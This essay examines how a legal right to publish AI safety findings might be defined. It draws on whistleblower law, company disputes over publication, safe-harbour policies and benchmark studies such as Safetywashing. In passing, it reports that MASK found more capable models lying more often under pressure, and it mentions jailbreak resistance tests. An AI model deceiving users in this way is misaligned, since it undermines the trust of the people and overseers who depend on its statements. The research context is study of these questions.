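# Defining which AI research findings would qualify as protected safety disclosures

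## What a right to publish safety findings would be, and why it needs a boundary

Much of the research on how advanced AI systems can cause harm takes place inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers there test models for dangerous abilities, look for signs of deception and design safeguards. Their contracts generally let the company decide which results become public. Proposals for a publication right would let researchers make safety findings public even if their employer objected.

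A safety finding is, roughly, a result about how an AI system can cause harm, or about how people can detect or prevent that harm. A legal rule needs a more precise definition, because someone must be able to tell whether the right covers a particular paper. Protected safety disclosures are the findings that a publication right or a whistleblower law would cover. Whether anyone can define them is a separate question from whether anyone should create the right.

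### How a paper leaves a frontier developer

A researcher's employment contract usually includes a confidentiality agreement. Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, writes in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that a company can define confidential information as everything about it that is not public. To publish a result, a researcher writes a draft and submits it for internal review. The reviewers can clear it, ask for cuts, delay it or refuse it. A researcher who publishes without clearance breaches the agreement and risks dismissal or a lawsuit.

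The best-known account of such a review is the Financial Times's spring 2025 report on Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that management held some papers back for up to six months and refused others, including those with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models and comparisons that put Gemini in a bad light. In some cases, management also blocked work that exposed vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, to avoid appearing hostile. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research, and acknowledged that its policy had changed. Most of this information comes from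 anonymous scientists, some of whom had left in frustration, but the company's reply does not contradict their general account.

Under a publication right, review could continue as before, but a refusal would no longer be final for the papers the right covers.

### Whistleblowing, reporting duties and safe harbours

People often confuse a publication right with three existing arrangements that resemble it. The closest is whistleblower protection, which *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes as employment law that stops employers from retaliating against workers who make reasonable disclosures. The conditions vary among US states, with California protecting reports of illegal acts and New York protecting reports of a serious and specific risk to public health or safety. The worker typically also needs reasonable cause to believe the allegation.

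Whether a disclosure is protected depends on who receives it as well as what it contains. A worker can disclose a problem to the employer, a government body or the public, but US law usually does not protect disclosure to the public. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal statute, exempts whistleblowers who disclose a trade secret to a lawyer or an official, or who file it under seal in court, but not those who take it to the press. Wilson and colleagues argue for stronger protection but would keep this limit. Under the law they propose, AI workers could show trade secrets to oversight bodies but could not publish them. They reason that disclosing a secret does commercial damage only when it reaches someone who will copy the company, which a regulator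 will not do.

Whistleblower protection also generally depends on wrongdoing or danger, and a research finding may involve neither. A new way to detect deception in AI models is a safety finding, but a company that declines to publish it usually breaks no law and puts nobody in immediate danger.

When a company has a duty to report, it writes the report itself. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that emphasise public reporting on catastrophic-risk evaluations and safety incidents, alongside whistleblower protections. The public may learn from such a report that an evaluation took place and how the company interprets the result. The researcher who ran the evaluation gains no say over the wording, and the company need not include results outside the listed risks.

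A safe harbour is a promise, from a developer or a legislature, that outside researchers who probe a model in good faith will not be sued or lose their accounts. Most of these researchers work from what they can learn from the public product, so they hold few of the developer's secrets.

Outside evaluators who work inside a developer's offices do hold such secrets, and the dispute over their reports looks much like the one over employees' papers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised these evaluators freedom in their work. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays that both companies nonetheless wanted strict control over what the evaluators could publish until at least 5 October 2026, because they feared exposing trade secrets. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details,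 and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new firms.

### The line that companies and staff already draw

OpenAI distinguished safety research from other research in its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles. The company published most of its AI research at the time, but it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this traditional publishing and make sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" more important. Safety was therefore both a reason to withhold research and a kind of research to share. OpenAI didn't define which concerns justified withholding results or which research counted as safety research, and it gave individual researchers no entitlement to publish. The company issued a new set of principles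 in 2026, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

Staff asked for something firmer in June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers, eleven of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter that the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed. In it Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower protection falls short because it focuses on illegal activity, while no regulation yet covers many of the risks that worry them. They called on companies to accept four principles:

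- The company will not forbid or punish risk-related criticism.
- It will provide an anonymous channel to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- It will let staff raise risk-related concerns with the public, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".
- It will not retaliate against people who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

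Saunders, who signed the letter, thinks the exception for trade secrets has a limit. He defines a trade secret as any information about internal systems that another organisation could use to replicate them, reducing the company's competitive advantage. He treats trade secrets as one kind of confidential information, which also includes internal discussions and safety systems that give no competitive edge. On his reading, employees may normally tell the public confidential information related to a concern, but not trade secrets. Once other processes have failed, the protection covers all confidential information related to the concern, including trade secrets, though employees should still reveal as little as possible.

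OpenAI makes a similar distinction as an employer. When it published a revised policy on raising concerns, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the policy protects employees who raise issues, including AI safety issues, but that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. So the company and its critics both distinguish safety concerns from trade secrets, but a research paper tends to contain both. Anyone can voice a concern in a sentence or two, but a finding convinces other scientists only if it comes with its methods and data, which often describe how the company's internal systems work.

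A dispute at Google DeepMind in November 2026 was about a different restriction, the non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even when the critic reveals nothing secret. The Washington Post had seen a British employee's contract in which the clause applied indefinitely after the job ended, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned in October over Google's military work and had spoken out despite her clause. Her case led colleagues to check their own contracts, and dozens of them joined an internal discussion, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

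Google made some concessions. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that an executive told British staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Google also dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Staff want the old contracts rewritten too. "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one said, in a remark that The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes from the Post.

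Both sides in this dispute also appealed to safety. Google said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility, and the researchers said the clause could keep them from warning the public about AI risks. Yet Liguori's complaint was about military contracts and involved no research finding. Removing the clause entirely would not create a right to publish, either. A former employee could then call the company careless, but any confidentiality agreement would still cover the results that might prove it. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, including by former workers, but Radar Digital notes that this protection depends on specific legal requirements and does not extend to all public criticism.

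### Six specimen findings

Six invented findings can serve as test cases for a definition. In each one, a researcher at a frontier developer wants to publish the finding and the company objects.

- **A.** A test shows that the company's model gives real help with a weapon. Few people would deny that this is a safety finding, but a full account of the test might itself help someone to build the weapon.
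- **B.** A training method reduces deception and also raises the model's general performance. The result is at once a safety finding and a capability finding, meaning a result about what an AI system can do or how to make it do more. The same method produces both effects, so the author cannot publish one half and keep back the other.
- **C.** The company's model is less safe than a rival's. The finding may contain no technical secret, only bad news for the company. Something close to it has already happened: researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.
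- **D.** A new architecture, the basic design of a model, makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Nobody has come to harm. To explain the problem, the author would have to describe the architecture, which may be among the company's most valuable secrets.
- **E.** The company's product is displacing workers. This is harm of a kind, though the product is doing exactly what its makers intended. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in frustration at limits on publishing certain kinds of work, and wrote in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* relays this from the magazine Wired.
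- **F.** A safeguard has a flaw that others could exploit. Other developers with the same flaw could repair it if they knew, and attackers could use it until they did.

Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it, which would arguably cover all six. That breadth suits a right to voice concerns. But if the same definition set the boundary of a right to publish whole papers, the company would have little control over what was published, because almost any detailed account of how a powerful model works has some bearing on how it could do harm.

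### Two errors and five tests

If the definition is too broad, companies would lose trade secrets through papers only loosely connected to safety, and dangerous methods would spread along with the warnings about them. The author of a protected paper may also be mistaken. Spider's Web argues, about the DeepMind staff, that criticising an employer does not make an employee an impartial judge, and that the employee may misjudge a risk or lack the full business context. A company that expected unwanted publication might also show sensitive results to fewer of its own safety researchers, which would defeat much of the purpose of the right.

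A definition can also protect too little, letting the company block the findings that outsiders most need. A vague definition has much the same effect. Wilson and colleagues argue that uncertainty about legal protection discourages AI employees from reporting even potentially catastrophic problems. They quote one employee who knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

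No one can recall a trade secret or a method of attack that was wrongly published. A company can still release a warning it wrongly withheld, but by then people may have suffered the harm.

A workable definition would have to pass five tests.

1. It covers the clear cases. A rule that leaves out specimen A has missed the point of the right, and a rule that takes in a paper on cheaper training has hardly any boundary.
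2. People can predict its result. A researcher must choose whether to publish before any ruling exists, with a job and perhaps a career at stake.
3. Independent judges agree. If two qualified readers of the same paper often reach opposite answers, the outcome depends on which of them happens to get the case.
4. Relabelling does not defeat it. An author can add a page about risk to a capability paper, and a company can call an embarrassing safety result a trade secret. Saunders foresees abuse on both sides. He describes an employee who puts intellectual property unrelated to any concern into a whistleblower form in the hope that it will leak, and he warns that companies have an incentive to draw the bounds of confidentiality so as to keep everything quiet.
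5. People can apply it in time. Wilson and colleagues report that US labour officials took nearly four years to investigate a complaint from John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing. At that pace a ruling on a paper about a current AI model would arrive after the model had gone out of use.

These tests conflict. A short list of named dangers would be quick to apply and easy to predict, but its drafters would probably not have thought to include specimen D. A broad standard such as "relevant to safety" would cover specimen D, but judges would disagree about B, C and E.

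## Defining safety findings by subject or by purpose

A simple definition could list the subjects that count as safety, such as deception, weapons or bias, or it could depend on why the researchers did the work. Both kinds of rule already exist for other purposes. Scholars who survey the literature have to decide which papers count as safety research, and US prosecutors have defined good-faith security research so they know which hackers not to charge.

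### How two surveys decided what to count

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers on "safe AI development", which they defined as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They included papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that were published on the website of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or had a first author who worked at one of them. Reviewers also had to judge each paper relevant from its title and abstract, or from the rest of the paper if they were unsure.

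Eighty papers qualified. Thirty-one dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training, and 19 with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model reasons from its internal numbers. Ten concerned robustness, or how well a model handles unusual inputs, and nine tested models for dangerous abilities. The other 11 covered smaller topics such as honesty and power-seeking. No papers fell into two of the eleven categories, which covered risks from AI systems interacting with one another and ways to contain a model that does not share its developer's aims. Delaney and colleagues included these two because they took their categories from research agendas and expert advice. A legislator who listed only the topics the three companies had published on by mid-2024 would have missed both.

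The survey's definition deliberately excludes research on systems already in use, technical work that supports regulation, and work on the wider setting in which AI operates, such as better cyberdefence. Its authors still call these topics potentially valuable.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, defined safety research much more broadly. Their "safety and reliability" research covers the whole life of a product, policy as well as technical work, and any effort to identify or reduce harms from AI. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. A search for 23 terms, among them "safety", "bias", "risk", "control" and "testing", cut the total by about half. They then used an OpenAI language model to filter out most of the rest, which left 383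 papers from companies and 795 from universities, and to sort these 1,178 papers into eight categories. The narrower survey has no counterpart to several of these categories, including ethics and bias, privacy, and the effects of products that manipulate or addict their users.

The totals of 80 and 383 company papers are not directly comparable, because the second survey covers more companies and years and counts any paper with at least one author who worked at one of those companies. The two definitions still give different results for some papers. Both surveys count a test of whether a model helps with bioweapons, but only the wider one counts a study of racial bias in a hiring tool.

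The wider survey also roughly indicates how much a broad right would cover. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers. If unpublished work has a similar mix, which outsiders cannot check, a company would lose the final say over roughly one paper in six.

Neither keyword searches nor language models would be dependable enough for a court. Words like "control" and "testing" are common throughout computer science, which is probably why the language model rejected so many of the papers the search found. An author could also pass a keyword test by adding the word "risk" to an abstract. Language models, for their part, give unstable answers. When the researchers asked one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic which of the testing papers were substantively about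 deployed systems, the estimates ranged from 15% to 35%. Both models left many papers unclassified, and Anthropic's model put most of those in the pre-deployment group only when the researchers pressed it.

Human readers would presumably do better, but Delaney and colleagues still had to choose the best fit for some papers that fitted several categories. They also acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. A few misfiled papers barely change a survey's percentages, but under a publication right, a researcher who misjudged the category would have broken a contract.

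### Catastrophe or any harm

The two surveys reflect an older disagreement about what "safety" should mean. Some researchers use the word only for catastrophic risks. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) collect examples of this usage, including one from a group of prominent scientists who describe the AI safety problem as a threat to the survival of humanity. The two philosophers argue against it and propose that a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Their definition covers work on bias, surveillance and economic harm as well as on terrorism and AI systems that escape human control.

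They ask which concept would be best to have. A good concept, they say, should explain why the central research projects belong together, and using it should help reduce harm. They think the catastrophic meaning does badly on both counts. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special link to catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training text contained such material. A research community that looked only at future catastrophes would also pass over projects and experts that could prevent other harms.

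They observe that two papers could report similar experiments on a current model, while only one includes the claim that the results will apply to more powerful systems. If safety research means research on catastrophic risk, only that paper clearly counts. This matters for a publication right because an author can add such a claim in a paragraph, and a company reviewer can just as easily ask for its removal. If the list of protected findings covered only catastrophic risk, whether a paper qualified would often depend on how it was presented.

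One worry about the broad meaning is that it would draw effort away from the worst dangers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it would not. Their reply is reasonable for research funding, because a funder can rank projects and give more to some than to others. A publication right cannot be scaled in this way, because it either covers a paper and overrides the employer's contract or does not apply. Someone could therefore agree with them about conferences and grants and still think that only a severe danger justifies overriding an employer's contract.

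The broad meaning leaves out much work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on building systems that help people flourish. It also often excludes work that questions whether an outcome is harmful, because safety research in this sense is meant to prevent outcomes already assumed to be harmful. These distinctions are more useful to a philosopher than to a researcher deciding whether to risk a job on them.

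US Senator Mark Warner also used the broad meaning when he asked the Copyright Office, in a letter, to protect research into safety flaws, "where safety includes bias and other harmful outputs" (Warner, 2024). The phrase "other harmful outputs" makes his list open-ended, but it is still narrower than the philosophers' definition, because a product can do harm without producing a harmful output.

### Disputes at Google and Meta

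Google drew up its own subject list in 2020 to decide which papers needed extra scrutiny. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reports that the company asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up "sensitive topics" such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race or gender. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) gives a fuller version of the list, which includes bias in Google's services, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend web content, China, insurance and the oil industry. Current and former employees said the new step was added to the standard review, which already checked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets.

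A safety list confined to catastrophe would have protected very little of this work. A broader list would have covered the studies of bias and probably those of recommendation systems and self-driving vehicles. Reuters also found that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. One senior manager told researchers writing a study on content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". Google declined to comment. An author given that instruction might be free to publish every measurement and still have to soften the conclusion, so a subject list would need a further rule on whether the author's interpretation is also protected.

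The best-known dispute of that year concerned "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who had helped build Google's AI ethics team, wrote it with colleagues. According to Fortune (2020), it highlighted racial bias in language models, one of which powered parts of Google's search results. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper from a conference. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because "it ignored too much relevant ...".

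Gebru then left the company, and she and Google disagree about how. Dean said she had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions. MIT Technology Review (2020) reports that Gebru said she had asked to negotiate. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, which reproduces emails from both of them, treats her departure as a dismissal.

"Stochastic Parrots" would count as safety research under the broad meaning but mostly not under the narrow one. But Dean objected to the paper's quality, which a list of subjects doesn't address. A company can call almost any unwelcome paper substandard, and will sometimes be right. If the right covered only sound research, someone would have to judge soundness, and the company's own reviewers would do so first. If it also covered weak research, companies would have to tolerate mistaken papers by their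 own staff about their products.

The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about the company's research on young people's safety in virtual reality. The employees alleged that company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked the work. Meta replied that the examples had been stitched together into a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues connected with its virtual reality division, including some on youth safety. Although the research clearly concerned safety, a right limited to AI might not have covered it, because much of the alleged danger came from other people in the virtual world. The definition of a safety finding would also have to specify how large a part AI must play in the harm.

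### Job losses

Specimen E, the finding that a company's product is displacing workers, has a close counterpart at OpenAI. The Wired report that described Tom Cunningham's departure also cited unnamed people who said the company had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. OpenAI answered that it had hired its first chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff after Cunningham left that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. OpenAI could still have held back particular papers, but outsiders can't easily test the allegation.

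The definitions lead to three different results for specimen E. Delaney and colleagues would exclude it, because it is neither technical research nor about large-scale misuse or accidents. Under the wider survey it would probably qualify, since one of the eight categories includes the societal impacts of AI products. But an economist writing about wages and occupations might use none of the 23 search terms, and the search would then exclude the paper before anyone considered its content. Strauss and colleagues also separately counted papers on neglected real-world risks, from medical uses to misinformation, with no category for job losses.

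Harding and Kirk-Giannini include economic harms in their definition, but a project must aim to prevent or reduce harm to count as safety research. Whether a study of job displacement qualifies therefore depends on the researcher's purpose, and an economist may simply want to measure what is happening. Displacement can also occur alongside lower prices and new kinds of work, and the economist may be studying whether it is harmful on balance.

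A legislature could add employment effects to the list, so that researchers would know findings about job losses are covered. But it is hard to find a reason for including job losses that wouldn't also bring in many other effects. If they count because some people lose when the product succeeds, then so do the electricity that data centres use and the income that artists lose to image generators. A drafter who leaves job losses out has to explain why bias in a hiring tool counts but another large and measurable effect on people's lives doesn't. Research cannot settle that choice, because people disagree about which harms a company should have to answer for in public.

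The choice of definition affects which findings reach the public. Only 4% of the company papers in the wider survey dealt with the neglected real-world risks, against 6% of the university papers. Strauss and colleagues suspect that commercial incentives discourage companies from studying or publicising findings that could hurt sales. The figures cover only published work, so they do not show whether companies suppress such findings or lack interest in the research. If the suspicion is right, a narrow list of subjects would protect research that companies already have reason to publish and leave out much of what they would rather keep quiet.

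### Good-faith research

Purpose tests come from computer security, where the same act can be a crime or a public service. The US Department of Justice adopted the best-known one in 2022, for cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, and its definition has three parts:

- The person accesses a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
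- The person works in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- The information serves "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of device or service, or of its users.

Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner fails the test, even if they call the work research. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to make a similar promise to outsiders who test released models. They extended the department's definition from security flaws to any unwanted behaviour that the company's usage policy normally forbids, and called the result safety research. Because the company writes that policy, it would have some influence over what counts as safety research, but it would not be the only judge of good faith, a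 power that Meta and Anthropic then reserved for themselves. Most of the proposed conditions concern conduct. Researchers must respect privacy, avoid damage, report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

An industry group tried to write a related definition into copyright rules. US law forbids bypassing the technical locks on software, and Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) proposed exempting "good-faith AI trustworthiness research". The proposal kept a purpose test, using the words "solely" and "primarily", and added a list of subjects: bias, discrimination, infringement and harmful outputs. The list was needed because researchers would have had little idea what "trustworthiness" covered without it.

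The Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for AI security research. Its head acknowledged that the research mattered but suggested that Congress and other agencies might be better placed to act, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The office also concluded that the law does not apply to some common testing techniques, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy considers a partial win.

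In February 2025, no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). A month later, Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, announced a follow-up paper by 34 authors with legal language that developers could adopt.

The main industry version came from HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with outsiders who look for flaws in their systems. Its legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* drops the word "solely" from its definition and covers work on any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". It protects only research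 on the systems of companies that adopt it, and it gives examples of conduct it may not protect, such as withholding findings until someone pays or copying a system to build a competing product. If the company and the researcher disagree about good faith, HackerOne advises them to consult established best practices, so that the company does not decide alone.

"Unintended outcome" is broader than "security flaw", but it would still exclude specimen E, where the product works as intended.

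Small changes of wording can also make a definition more favourable to the company. IBM (2025) copied most of the Justice Department's definition but required researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". If applied to employees' papers, such a clause could exclude specimen C, the finding that the company's model is less safe than a rival's, because an accurate comparison might hurt sales. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's policy protects only people who test for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. The policy also supports researchers' right to disclose what they find, and asks them to coordinate the timing.

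Some outside evaluators sort their findings by type to decide when to publish. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which attackers could exploit soon and which have a specific technical fix. Most of the problems Transluce studies are behavioural flaws, which the policy treats as a separate category. Transluce keeps its freedom to publish good-faith research in both categories, so misclassifying a finding would affect when a report is published more than whether it is published.

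### Why purpose is harder to judge for employees

When an outsider enters a system uninvited, their conduct usually shows whether they came to test it or to exploit it. Investigators can look at how much data the person copied, whether they asked for money and whether they reported the flaw. A policy can also give examples of bad purposes, because they are few and familiar.

An employee has permission to use the system, and the company usually has several reasons for assigning the work. Delaney and colleagues describe three incentives for companies to do safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and more useful products. Training with human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful to users. The researchers will also have their own motives, such as protecting the public or building a career. A test that required safety to be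 the sole purpose would exclude nearly all of this work. Requiring safety to be the primary purpose would include more of it, but the adjudicator would have to rank motives that the people involved may never have ranked.

It is also unclear whose purpose should count. For example, the company may have paid for specimen B, the training method that reduces deception and improves general performance, because it wanted a better product. The team's leader may have cared about deception, and a junior colleague may have wanted a publication. The best evidence of purpose would be project proposals, budgets and team names, most of which the company controls. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies have been integrating their research teams tightly with product teams. Under a purpose test, such a reorganisation could turn safety research into product research even if the experiments stayed the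 same. Researchers, in turn, could try to qualify for protection by writing "to improve safety" in every proposal.

A test based on purpose has to specify whether it means the purpose of the research or the purpose of publishing it. The researchers who invented specimen D, the new architecture that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, probably wanted a faster or more capable model and noticed the drawback afterwards. If the original purpose counts, the right would exclude their warning but protect a trick for cheaper training that a safety team found by chance. If the purpose of publishing counts, specimen D qualifies, but protection depends on the author's state of mind. A resentful researcher could not publish a paper that a conscientious one could, although readers would learn the same thing from either.

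The Justice Department's condition on how people use the information also fits publication badly. An outsider who privately reports a flaw to the product's maker has some control over what happens next. Once a paper is public, competitors and attackers can use it in ways its author didn't intend.

A definition could avoid these difficulties by disregarding intent and classifying a finding by what a competent reader would mainly use it for. The evidence would then be the paper itself, which the company and the researcher can both read. But this test would depend on the finding's likely effects, so it would no longer really be a purpose test.

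Good faith could still play a smaller role, as a condition added to another definition. It would exclude an employee who demands payment for silence, passes results to a competitor or, as in Saunders's example, misuses a whistleblower form. These cases depend on conduct that an adjudicator can check, much as they do for outsiders.

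## Telling safety findings from capability findings

A rule that doesn't consider motives can still be based on what a paper would change once others read it. The right would cover papers that help developers make AI systems safer, but not papers that help them make more powerful ones. Many papers do both, in different ways.

### Methods, tests and insights

Some methods improve both safety and performance, as specimen B does. The best-known real example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers people would rate highly. A model that does what people want is less likely to misbehave and is also a better product.

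Other safety methods either do not change performance or reduce it, a loss that developers call a safety tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that mixes synthetic data into a model's early training text, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. Such a paper is easy to classify as a safety finding, because a competitor who copied the method would get a better-behaved model with little added capability.

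When a test finds a dangerous ability, the safety finding is also a capability finding. Specimen A, for example, shows that the company's model gives real help with a weapon. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with safety and alignment research, which must demonstrate what nobody can make it do. A legal rule based on this contrast would protect a paper showing that a safeguard holds up under attack, but it would exclude specimen A and every other test that found a dangerous ability.

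Interpretability findings can serve either safety or capability. Someone who understands a model's internal calculations might use that knowledge to catch a model deceiving its users or to design a more efficient one. Nobody can split a paper on such a finding into safety and capability parts, because it reports a single discovery and the uses come later.

### How *Safetywashing* measured the overlap

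*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the overlap between safety and capability. The researchers worried that a company could train a bigger model and advertise the resulting rise in safety scores as safety research. To rule this out, they proposed defining AI safety, within machine learning, as research goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". They then checked which safety benchmarks, or standard tests, met that description.

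They began by building a measure of general capability from the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units.

Next they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this combination captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. They used each model's value on this combination as its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, a strong open model of early 2024, scored 4.85, and a very small model from the Qwen family scored −7.56.

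Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, oriented so that a higher score meant a safer model. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the order is identical, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, they noted that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and that the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

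| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
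| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ruthless conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks closely tracked general capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them by making the model bigger, without any work on safety. Ren and colleagues also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capability. Although ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, ETHICS mostly measures knowledge and MACHIAVELLI measures behaviour.

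Two reviewers could disagree about whether the same calibration paper is safety research if they use different formulas to measure calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated with accuracy at 95.5% across the chat models, while the root mean square calibration error correlated at 20.1% on the same questions. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model can get a better score even if its confidence is no better calibrated.

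The weapons result bears directly on specimen A. Models' safety scores on WMDP have a strong negative correlation with their capability scores, so if "separable" meant statistically unrelated, a test for weapons knowledge would not qualify as safety research. Ren and colleagues avoid this by treating only a high positive correlation as a warning sign. A statute that borrowed their definition would have to state that limit explicitly.

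### Measurements since 2024

The models in that study are now far behind the state of the art. Researchers have since built safety tests that correlate less with capability, and have found that the correlations are unstable.

The clearest example of a test that separates safety from capability is in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares its first author with *Safetywashing*. The researchers gave each model a task that pressured it to state something false, then asked it neutral questions to establish what it believed, and counted a contradiction between the statement and the belief as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (correlations of 87.3% and −59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10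 between safety and general quality (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match).

*PropensityBench* measured general quality with LMArena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. *Safetywashing* included the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, among alignment benchmarks. It also examined GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a test for research on supervising advanced AI. Two years later, other researchers used GPQA to measure knowledge. A regulation that listed approved safety tests in 2024 would already contain several that researchers now use to measure capability.

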